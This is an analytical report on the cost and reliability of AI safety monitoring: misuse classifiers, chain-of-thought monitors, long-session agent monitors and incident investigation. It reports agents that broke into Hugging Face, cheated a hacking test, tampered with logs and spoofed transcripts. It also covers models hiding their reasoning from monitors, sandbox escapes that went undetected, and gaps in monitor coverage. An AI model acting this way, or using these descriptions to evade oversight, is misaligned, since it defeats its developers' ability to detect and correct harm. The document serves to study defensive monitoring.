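Anthropic needed broader blocking monitors for Fable 5 too, because the model is good enough at hacking and biology to help skilled attackers. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic later added a narrow set of AI development tasks. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. If the flag is wrong, this does less harm than a refusal, so Anthropic could make the classifiers stricter.

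Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it had deliberately made the classifiers cautious and that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That limit is 100 times the 0.05% refusal rate on Sonnet 4.5, but the two are not directly comparable because a session can contain many requests and some of the interventions were correct.

The rerouting could easily reduce the service's value to users by as much as the classifiers cost Anthropic. If 4% of sessions switch to Opus and its answers are worth a quarter less to the user, the service loses 1% of its value, which is about the same as the compute overhead of the January system. By default, a conversation in Anthropic's apps stays on Opus after a switch, so one false alarm can affect many later answers.

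Customers pay part of the cost directly. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they are charged for some requests that the classifiers block before Claude writes anything, including those flagged for biology. Anthropic charges for these to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does not charge for requests blocked at that stage as hacking, where false positives are more common. If a classifier interrupts a reply, the customer pays for the partial reply and for the answer Opus gives instead.

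The classifiers affected biologists the most. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it is hard to tell medical research from weapons research. For example, a scientist working on a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Anthropic estimated that developing a narrower classifier before launch would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

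In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with a more detailed constitution and new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85%. Anthropic was therefore willing to let Fable 5 answer most of the biology requests that the classifier's first version had rerouted two months earlier. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to another model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug development.

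False alarms also affect work unrelated to the subjects the classifiers cover. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to the public and offers Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a footnote in Anthropic's comparison of the two. On Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models carry out command-line tasks, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos because its cybersecurity classifiers intervened in tasks unrelated to hacking.

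*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8 instead. Some testers also withheld confidential questions because Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that involve many separate requests.

The compute overhead on Fable 5 is unknown. The January design still seems to be in use, since *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the same arrangement on the newer Claude Opus 5, in which a probe checks every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model. But the 5.5% escalation rate was for weapons alone. Ordinary programming looks much more like hacking than like weapons research, so the second stage probably checks a larger share of requests on Fable 5. However, Fable 5 is presumably larger than Sonnet 4.5, which would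 lower the percentage overhead of the same second stage.

### Releases that wait for better classifiers

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it accepted many false alarms from its misuse classifiers to avoid a delay. By November 2026 it had decided to delay releases instead. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's plans for slowing down in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

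Such a delay can cost far more than running the classifiers. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a quarter, a made-up but modest figure for a company that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute. Each month of waiting would then cost about $330 million in revenue, while using 1% of that compute for classifiers would cost about $33 million a month. The net loss from waiting would be smaller than the lost revenue, because Anthropic would save some compute by not serving the model. Even if the net loss were only half as large, Anthropic could spend five times as much on classifiers and still lose less than it would by waiting, if the extra compute made them good enough to release the model on time.

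However, extra compute might not be enough. Anthropic fixed most of the false alarms in biology by rewriting the rules with experts and generating better training data, which took several weeks. A larger classifier trained on the old rules would probably have kept rerouting the same harmless questions.

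## OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning

In August 2026 OpenAI expanded its monitoring to guard against models that take harmful actions nobody asked for, whereas Anthropic's misuse classifiers mostly guard against users who want harmful help. One reason was that in July, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The other was that on 7 August, early results for Astra, a model still in development, were so strong that OpenAI could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed in September that Astra had reached that level.

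According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already ran monitors on many of its frontier training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on the tests where the July incident happened. OpenAI later ran its newer monitors on the records of the incident and found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. This result may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident.

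### What the 20% covers

The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it checks. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, uses tools. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.) For Astra, OpenAI's own statements extend the requirement to all inference with tools, including everyday use by staff, though The Next Web describes it as covering all Astra inference. Limiting the requirement to tool use makes some sense, since a model without tools can only write text.

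The 20% figure is an estimate across very different kinds of work, and OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between them. The figure also applies only to inference. Reinforcement learning alternates between inference, when the model attempts tasks, and updates to the model's parameters. If inference took 70% of a training run's compute, monitoring would add 14% to the total.

In an interview quoted in the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitors. But OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total compute it monitors.

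A spokesperson told The Register that customers will not pay for the monitoring because the cost comes from internal research. Two weeks after announcing the 20% overhead, however, OpenAI said it would also run similar monitors on customers' use of Astra. *Path to Astra* does not give the overhead for these monitors. If it were also 20%, monitoring a task that cost $1 in inference would cost another 20 cents, which OpenAI would have to absorb or include in its prices.

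Customers bear the burden of false alarms. OpenAI warns that the monitors may stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work that seems unrelated to hacking. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but when a company uses Astra through its own software, the task stops.

Apart from the cost of monitoring, OpenAI lost time to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its newest models. It used the pause to extend its monitoring and secure its research systems. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still on hold in September.

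In compute alone, the monitoring will probably cost more than the pause. A 20% overhead uses as much compute in ten weeks as two idle weeks waste. Over a year, it uses about five times as much. This comparison assumes that the paused machines stood idle, but OpenAI could use some of them for other work, which would make the pause cheaper. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out the revenue lost if a model comes out later. It also leaves out investigating the incident, on which METR alone spent roughly $400,000 in model usage, according to Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

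### Why it costs more than a misuse classifier

OpenAI's system is a cascade like Anthropic's, but with more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automatic layers: activation probes, a language-model reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. Human responders come after these layers. The probes run on every token the model writes.

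Suppose an agent assigned to fix a broken program starts searching for passwords. A probe might react to the model's activations and escalate the case. The reviewer would then read the agent's reasoning and actions to find out whether the program needs a password to run. If the reviewer could not tell, the investigative agent could go through the whole session to see what the user had allowed and what the original agent did with the passwords it found. If the original agent appeared to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system would page the safety, security and research teams.

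The probes probably account for very little of the 20%, since a linear probe on every layer needs about 0.002% of a typical model's compute. The rest depends on how much activity the probes escalate and how much compute the later stages use. Anthropic's system adds 1% overhead and escalates 5.5% of exchanges, which implies that checking an exchange in the second stage takes about 18% as much compute as producing it. If OpenAI's probes also escalated 5.5%, checking the escalated activity would have to take about 3.6 times as much compute as producing it. If they escalated 20%, it would take about the same amount.

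Even the 3.6 figure is plausible, because a reviewer as large as the monitored model uses about as much compute to read a token as the model used to write it. The reviewer then uses additional compute to reason about what it has read, and an investigative agent may read everything again along with records from other systems.

OpenAI has a good reason to use large models as reviewers, because larger and more capable models were generally better monitors in its tests. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an earlier system that used a strong model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to read coding agents' reasoning and tool use after each session ended, and sent suspicious cases to people.

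The reviewer's task is also harder than a weapons classifier's. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, but the reviewer has to recognise unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, all of which can consist of ordinary commands. Deleting a folder, for example, might be what the user wanted, or it might destroy a month of work. The judgement depends on context, as it does for the people who judge bullying on Facebook.

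Longer reasoning raises the dollar cost of monitoring, but length alone does not raise it much as a percentage of the cost of running the agent. An agent may write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short action, and a monitor that reads them all needs far more compute than one that checks a chatbot's answer. But the agent also needs more compute to write those tokens.

### The monitorability tax

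A developer can also make monitoring more reliable by changing the monitored model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how much difference this makes, and defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated.

The researchers built 13 evaluations with 24 environments, the settings in which the models worked. In some evaluations, they changed one thing, such as adding a hint to a question, and tested whether a monitor could tell that the change had affected the model's behaviour. Others used problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems, and tested whether the monitor could identify which solution the model had used. The remaining evaluations tested whether the monitor could predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether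 a program worked or had passed its tests without working.

In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they read the model's chain of thought than when they saw only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Exceptions included a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, where monitorability was very low.

OpenAI studied the effect of size by training a series of models, the largest with about 100 times as much compute as the smallest. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks, and ran it at several levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI found that a small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its reasoning can happen in its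 activations without appearing in the text.

A developer that chooses the smaller model incurs what OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The developer either uses extra inference compute to get the same capability or accepts slightly lower capability than the large model would have reached with the same extra compute.

The table gives an invented example in which two models solve the same task equally well and a monitor with 50 billion parameters reads everything they write. Compute is in trillions of FLOP, assuming two FLOP per parameter per token.

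| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens written | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Compute to write them | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Compute to monitor them | 200 | 1,200 |
| Total | 1,800 | 3,600 |

The small model costs 50% more to run than the larger one. With monitoring included, it costs twice as much, because the monitor has six times as many tokens to read. A cascade in which the monitor read only 10% of the text would avoid most of that further increase, and the small model would cost about 56% more in total. Users would still wait twice as long, even if the small model wrote three times as fast.

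The size of the tax for real agents is uncertain. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well. The researchers also measured capability on maths, science and coding, the same subjects the models had trained on, and did not consider waiting time.

Asking the model about its work afterwards may be a cheaper way to get more evidence. When OpenAI asked its models questions such as whether they had done "something sketchy", the reasoning they produced while answering helped monitors, especially when the original reasoning had been short. The final answers helped less, because they left out information that appeared in the reasoning. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. A developer can limit the questions to sessions that look suspicious. If each session ran to 20,000 tokens, each follow-up took 500 and the developer questioned 5% of sessions, the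 model would write only 0.125% more tokens.

OpenAI had earlier used the term "monitorability tax" for something a developer gives up during training. In the 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*, researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that a monitor approved of. A little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved, but too much taught it to hide its intentions while it kept cheating. A developer that wants honest reasoning may therefore have to give up a useful training method. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that it still aimed to avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought.

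### Evidence that reasoning is becoming harder to monitor

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called this kind of monitoring a new and fragile opportunity that might not last. In March 2026 OpenAI still had reassuring evidence that its models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning, even when told that a monitor would read it.

Astra was harder to monitor than OpenAI's earlier models. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's own tests also found that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post quotes Astra's system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes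 with a model.

An OpenAI study published in November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), helps explain the change. It measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Models got better at unwritten reasoning with improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and with some changes to model design. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning.

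These abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, since a model that can hide its reasoning may not do so. This may explain why the reinforcement learning result looks worse than the December 2025 result, in which two of OpenAI's large training runs showed no meaningful loss of monitorability. Still, Wang and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

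UK AISI found similar changes in models from more than one developer. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its steps, compared with about six minutes for the previous best model tested. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, though their ability to do this over tens of thousands of words was still limited.

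The institute also told models to try to escape from a sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. One was a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest simulated sandbox, it escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

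### The price of the same reliability

If models write down less of their reasoning, a developer has to find more evidence of harm elsewhere, such as in the models' actions. Suppose a monitor needs to catch 95% of harmful sessions, and it catches every one in which the written reasoning reveals the harm. If the reasoning reveals the harm in 90% of harmful sessions, the monitor has to catch half of the remaining sessions from the model's actions. If the reasoning reveals it in only 60%, the monitor has to catch 87.5% of the remaining sessions from actions.

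Giving the monitor more compute for reasoning may be an expensive way to achieve that, since it helps less when the monitor cannot read the chain of thought. A developer could also escalate more activity to the later stages, although this would not recover reasoning that the model never wrote. Those stages probably account for nearly all of the 20%, so doubling the activity they read would raise the overhead to about 40%.

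The November study suggests that developers will have to make sacrifices to reverse the trend. They want better pretraining because it makes models more capable, but it also helps models reason without writing. Going back to a smaller model that reasons at length would mean accepting the monitorability tax, which would rise if competitors' large models kept improving. Avoiding model-written training data might preserve monitorability with a smaller sacrifice, but developers would lose a convenient source of data.

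Money could also be spent on a stronger sandbox. In the institute's sandbox test, the monitor did well when escaping took complicated actions, so a stronger sandbox may reduce how good the monitor has to be. OpenAI already does some of this by isolating its research systems from one another and from the internet. This isolation takes a lot of engineering, but much of its cost is fixed, whereas the cost of a larger monitor grows with every token.

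The overhead percentage may not show that a monitor is missing more harm. If a model writes half as much reasoning, its monitor also has half as much to read. The dollar cost of monitoring could then fall and the percentage stay at 20%, even as the monitor missed more harm.

### Substitutes for written reasoning

The decline of written reasoning would matter less if monitors could use other evidence. Activation probes are the most obvious candidate because they can detect things the model never writes down. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) found a clear signal in models' activations during reward hacking, which is earning a reward without doing the task as intended, and introduced probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this result because it sells tools for examining models' internals, but OpenAI and Anthropic already use probes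 as their first stage of monitoring.

Monitoring with probes instead of the chain of thought would use almost no compute, but confirming what the probes find could be much more expensive. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of those with a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. A reviewer can dismiss many of the false alarms by reading the agent's reasoning. If a tenth of them couldn't be dismissed this way because the reasoning was too sparse, people would have to examine about 1,000 sessions a day. At half an hour each, that would take more than 60 full-time staff.

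*Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI relies on it for. It argues that OpenAI has no promising backup plan and that other methods are unlikely to be ready in time, though OpenAI is investing in several.

Training may also make models' reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its final output. This avoids the direct incentive to fool a monitor that caused problems in OpenAI's 2025 experiment, because the reward does not depend on satisfying one. The method improved monitorability in all three models tested, including one trained to evade a monitor. The reasoning of all three had become harder to monitor before the extra training.

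A developer would pay for this training once per model, so the cost per task would be small if the model were heavily used. But if the training led the model to write more, inference and monitoring would cost more on every task. It's also unclear how well the method would work on a model like Astra, which can solve hard problems without writing anything down.

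## Following and investigating long agent sessions

The later stages of OpenAI's cascade may read an agent's whole session, which gets expensive when the agent works for hours. A session grows with every step, so a monitor that rereads it from the beginning at each check has more to read each time. A monitor that reads only the latest step costs much less but can miss harm spread over many steps.

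### Reading once and rereading

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formula for what it costs to monitor one session. Added up over all the monitor's checks, it is

cost = input price × tokens read + output price × samples × tokens written.

"Samples" is the number of verdicts the monitor writes at each check. For most of their monitors, Pramod and colleagues averaged five.

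Suppose a session has 100 messages of 1,000 tokens each, including user requests, agent messages and tool results. A monitor that reads each message once reads 100,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole session after every message reads 1,000 tokens at the first check, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last, for a total of 5.05 million, or about 50 times as many. In a session of 1,000 messages, it would read about 500 times as many, because the first monitor's token count grows in proportion to the session's length and the second's grows with the square of the length.

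False alarms also become more likely as a session gets longer. If a monitor flags one in 1,000 harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag about 10% of harmless sessions with 100 messages and 63% of those with 1,000. At a false positive rate that would be fine for a chatbot, false alarms could therefore interrupt most long agent tasks.

### Caching, summaries and fewer checks

The table compares several ways to follow a session. The assumed prices for the monitor are $2 per million input tokens, $10 per million output tokens, and a tenth of the normal input price for text it has recently processed. The monitored agent is assumed to cost five times as much per token as the monitor and to write half of the messages. The costs exclude the monitor's verdicts, which are usually short.

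| Method | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Read each message once | $0.20 | $2 |
| Reread everything after each message | $10.10 | $1,001 |
| The same, with caching | $1.19 | $102 |
| Reread everything after every tenth message | $1.10 | $101 |
| The same, with caching | $0.29 | $12 |
| Read a summary and the latest messages | $1.70 | $17 |
| Running the agent itself | $5.45 | $280 |

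Caching stores the intermediate results for text that a model has already processed, and the monitor still has the whole session available. But the stored results take up a lot of memory, so providers keep them only for a limited time. If the agent waits for hours on a slow program, the monitor may have to process the entire session again at full price. Caching also works only for text at the start of the input that is identical from one check to the next, so instructions that change between checks have to come after the transcript.

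With caching, a monitor that rereads the session after every message adds 22% to the agent's cost in the shorter session and 36% in the longer one. The dollar cost of monitoring rises steeply with the session's length, but so does the agent's cost, because the agent also rereads its own history before each step. That rereading makes up about 90% of the agent's cost in the longer session. The percentage added by monitoring therefore does not keep growing with the square of the session's length.

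Checking only every tenth message cuts the cost by roughly another factor of ten in long sessions, but the agent can do a lot between checks. In one of the two kinds of attack that Pramod and colleagues studied, the harm was typically complete just one message after the agent's first harmful message. A monitor that checked every tenth message would check one of those two messages only about a fifth of the time. Otherwise, it could still detect the attack later, but not prevent it.

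In the summary method, the monitor reads up to ten recent messages along with a 2,000-token summary of the earlier messages, and it rewrites the summary every ten messages. This costs more than caching in the short session but much less in the long one, because the monitor never reads more than 12,000 tokens at once. However, the summary may leave out a detail, such as the creation of a new email account, that looks harmless at the time but matters 200 messages later.

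Summaries can also cause false alarms. Pramod and colleagues tested a monitor in which one model read the untrusted material and summarised it for a second model, which judged the session. This monitor gave about a quarter of harmless sessions the highest possible suspicion score. A follow-up test suggested that the summary had biased the second model towards a finding of harm. Another two-part monitor, whose first model passed on quotations instead of a summary, did not have this problem.

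A monitor could also keep a running record of suspicious events instead of a general summary. Pramod and colleagues describe a study by Hills and others in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Giving monitors more of the history did not help. The only monitor that caught the agent tracked how suspicious signs built up over time.

### What rereading buys

The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts and covers two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys it as if it came from the user. Pramod and colleagues took the tasks from earlier benchmarks and had Google's Gemma 4 model write the agent's messages. The model also simulated the tool results in the decomposition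 sessions.

A monitor can catch an attack too late to stop it, so the benchmark also scores timing. Each harmful session has a "harm window", which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that completes the attack. In one 72-message session, the agent drafts a phishing email early on, commits to sending it at message 25, collects passwords from the replies and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag from message 25 to 68 counts as well timed. The typical window is ten messages for decomposition attacks and two for prompt injection.

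The next table shows how four monitors performed when Gemma 4 also served as the monitoring model. Each could flag at most 10% of harmless sessions. The benchmark does not report dollar costs, so the second column shows how much each monitor would read in the 100-message session above, where half the messages are the agent's.

| Monitor | Tokens read | Decomposition: caught | First flag in window | Injection: caught | First flag in window |
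|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each agent message alone | 50,000 | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Rereads everything, judges the overall intent | 5.05 million | 96% | 17% | Unusable | Unusable |
| Rereads everything, judges the agent's latest action | 2.55 million | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Picks out quotations, then judges the action | Over 2.55 million | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

Rereading the session reduced the share of missed decomposition attacks from 22% to about 6% and nearly eliminated missed injections, but without caching it required about 50 times as much reading. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on what the agent could do. It might be for an agent that can move money or change a company's systems, but probably not for one that sorts photographs.

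What a monitor judged mattered even more than how much it read. The second monitor read the most but was useless against injection, because it reacted to the malicious instruction even when the agent ignored it. At every setting, it flagged at least 63% of harmless sessions. The third monitor read the same history but judged only what the agent was doing, at about half the reading cost.

The timing results are better than they look, because nearly all the badly timed flags came too early rather than too late. Of the 21 early flags that Pramod and colleagues examined, 18 were on preparations such as drafting a phishing email or looking up a target's details, two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was a mistake. Early flags still create work, because someone has to decide whether to stop an agent that has not yet done anything harmful. The timing figures also use the best threshold,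 chosen after the fact. With thresholds fixed in advance, the share of decomposition attacks flagged inside the window was about 12 percentage points lower on average.

The false positive limit of 10% is far too high for a large service. In the earlier example of a million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful, the third monitor would catch about 94 of the harmful sessions and wrongly flag about 100,000 others, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct. When Pramod and colleagues tried a limit of 2%, no setting could meet it for five of the six combinations of main monitor and attack type, because too many harmless sessions received the highest score.

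Sessions in which the agent refuses to do harm create more false alarms. The researchers made versions of the decomposition attacks in which the agent declined at the first harmful step. Monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of these sessions with most of the models tested. Monitors that judged overall intent flagged 82–99%, and usually treated the refusal as evidence of a malicious plan. These flags prevent no harm, since the agent was going to refuse anyway, but they use up reviewers' time.

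### Smaller models and longer reasoning

A developer can also save money by using a smaller monitoring model. Pramod and colleagues ran the action-judging monitor on four sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, again with a false positive rate of at most 10%.

| Parameters | Decomposition attacks caught | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 78% | 46% |
| 4 billion | 90% | 73% |
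| 9 billion | 93% | 88% |
| 27 billion | 95% | 99.8% |

The model with 9 billion parameters needs about a third as much compute as the largest model and caught nearly as many decomposition attacks. But it missed 12% of injections, while the largest missed almost none. A developer that tested monitors on only one kind of attack could easily choose one that was too small.

Ready-made safety classifiers had a similar weakness. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model from Meta, caught 83% of decomposition attacks but only 49% of injections. It sorts text into categories of harmful content, and none of them covers an agent that obeys an instruction its user never gave.

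Longer reasoning was a poor use of money in these tests. Pramod and colleagues compared four monitoring prompts with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They measured detection as the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful session higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. With Gemma 4, reasoning used 49 to 80 times as many output tokens and raised this measure by 0.013 to 0.036. With Qwen3.6, it used 38 to 113 times as many and lowered the measure by 0.004 to 0.024.

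At $10 per million output tokens, the cost of one of the Qwen3.6 prompts rose from about a quarter of a cent to 24 cents per session, more than it costs to read every message once in the 100-message example. OpenAI had found that weak monitors improve with more reasoning, especially when they can read a strong agent's chain of thought. The two results may differ because the benchmark's attacks can mostly be recognised from what the agent does, so the monitor has less to work out.

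Spending the money on monitors that differ from one another may be more promising. Pramod and colleagues cite a study in which combining three different monitors brought 2.4 times as much improvement as combining three copies of the same one.

Higher spending can also hide a broken monitor, because a developer that looks only at the bill may assume the monitor is checking more thoroughly. When the researchers ran Qwen3.6 with its default settings, it used up its output allowance on reasoning before it gave a score, and the software recorded every missing score as "safe". Output rose from 3,900 to 13,900 tokens per session, while detection fell to chance.

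All of these results come from artificial sessions that one model wrote, and most of the sessions are probably easier to catch than real attacks. The researchers had another model reword some of the harmful sessions to get them past the monitors. It could not change what the agent had done, and it succeeded in at most five of 40 cases. SLEIGHT-Bench is a separate set of 40 attacks designed to evade monitors. At a false positive rate of 1%, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 failed to catch 20 of them in any of ten attempts.

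### Monitors that read activations

A monitor that reads the agent's activations needs only a small extra calculation, like the probes in Anthropic's misuse classifiers, because the agent has already processed its history. Goodfire reported in October 2026 that its activation monitors cost about $185 per million exchanges, compared with about $200,000 for an external model that reads the text. It also reported that they caught 93% of malicious hacking sessions on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

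The external model's price works out at 20 cents per exchange, enough to read 100,000 tokens at $2 per million, so the comparison is most relevant to long sessions. For a 2,000-token chat, an external model at that rate would cost only 0.4 cents, and the activation monitor would be about 20 times cheaper instead of about 1,100 times.

The total cost depends on the false positive rate because flagged exchanges have to be checked. If the activation monitor wrongly flagged 1% of a million harmless exchanges and the external model checked them, the second stage would cost $2,000, about 11 times as much as the first. The whole cascade would still cost only about 1% as much as sending every exchange to the external model. At a false positive rate of 10%, it would cost about 10% as much.

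Google's experience supports this kind of combination. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that pairing probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks with a prompted language model gave the best accuracy at low cost. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. But the study tested probes on users' prompts, which is a simpler job than following an agent through hundreds of actions.

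Activation monitors also need access to the model's internal activations. The developer of a closed model has this access, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model. A bank that uses a closed model over the internet does not have it, so it has to rely on the developer's monitoring or pay to have the text read.

### Checking before or after an action

Coding agents used to need their users' permission for many actions, which made long unattended sessions impractical. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer automatic alternatives. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a classifier approves or blocks actions. In OpenAI's Codex, auto-review sends the agent's permission requests, such as requests to act outside its sandbox, to a second agent.

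Both systems let routine actions, such as reading a file in the project, go ahead without review. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier's calls count towards the customer's usage and delay the actions being checked, which are mainly commands and network access.

Checking only the risky actions keeps the cost down. Suppose ten of the agent's 50 actions in the 100-message session need a check, and they are spread evenly. If the monitor rereads the session with caching each time, the checks cost $0.29, as in the table above. Reading the whole session once after it finishes costs $0.20. Checking in advance therefore costs only about 45% more, as long as the developer can tell which actions are risky. Assuming each check takes three seconds, the agent would wait 30 seconds in total, compared with two and a half minutes if all 50 actions needed approval.

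When a monitor checks actions before the agent takes them, a false alarm at midnight may leave the agent idle until its user returns in the morning. A developer can reduce this idle time by letting the agent look for a safer way to do the task, but that also gives a misbehaving agent another attempt.

Reviewing afterwards is enough when the harm can be undone, as with a bad change to code that nobody has used yet. But stolen data cannot be recovered, and agents act quickly. In the July break-in, OpenAI's models took about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to an analysis by Hugging Face reported in The Decoder. That is an average of one every 12 seconds. Even if a monitor had met OpenAI's later target of alerting staff within 30 minutes, the models could have taken about 150 more actions before the alert. In fact, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic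 behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible.

Checks in advance might not have stopped a determined agent either. Anthropic researchers found in October 2026 that stopping determined misbehaving agents at an acceptable cost was still an unsolved problem.

### Investigating an incident

The most expensive kind of monitoring is a thorough investigation after something has gone wrong. To investigate the July incident, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and produced a 91-page report, according to Platformer. In a post of 14 October 2026, METR said it had spent about $400,000 on API credits, which pay for the use of AI models.

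That is about $67,000 a day. Three researchers at an assumed $2,000 a day each would have cost $6,000 a day, or $36,000 for the six days. But they could not have read all the material in that time. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they were not supposed to have, according to a company blog post by noze, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Three people splitting the messages and reading for eight hours a day would have had about seven seconds per message, with no time to look at anything else the agents did.

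The money paid for a fairly detailed account of what happened. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher from Redwood, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then worked together for days to get the test's scoring program to accept the cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to noze, their apparent motive was to find out how the scoring program worked.

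A monitor that examined each agent separately could have missed much of this, because the plan was spread over hundreds of sessions. Searching across sessions takes more work than following one. Comparing every pair of 1,200 agents would require about 720,000 comparisons. Reading the shared message board would take much less work, but the developer would have to know it existed.

The investigators also had to work out which records they could trust. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. A monitor that takes transcripts as accurate would be misled by these, however closely it checked them. To detect spoofing, a developer has to pay to store separate records from the machines and networks the agents used, and to compare them with the transcripts.

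Six days was not long enough to establish why the models behaved this way. The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July, which OpenAI had defined as the period of the incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants a full inquiry to include running the models involved and analysing their training data. Investigators who can rerun a model can change one thing at a time, such as the wording of its task, and see whether it still misbehaves. Without reruns, they can describe the agents' behaviour and read their stated reasons, but they have much less evidence about the cause.

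METR estimated that a rigorous two-month inquiry would cost more than $10 million. Sixty days at the earlier daily rate would cost about $4 million in API credits, so METR evidently expects a full inquiry to cost more per day as well. The experiments would probably account for part of the difference.

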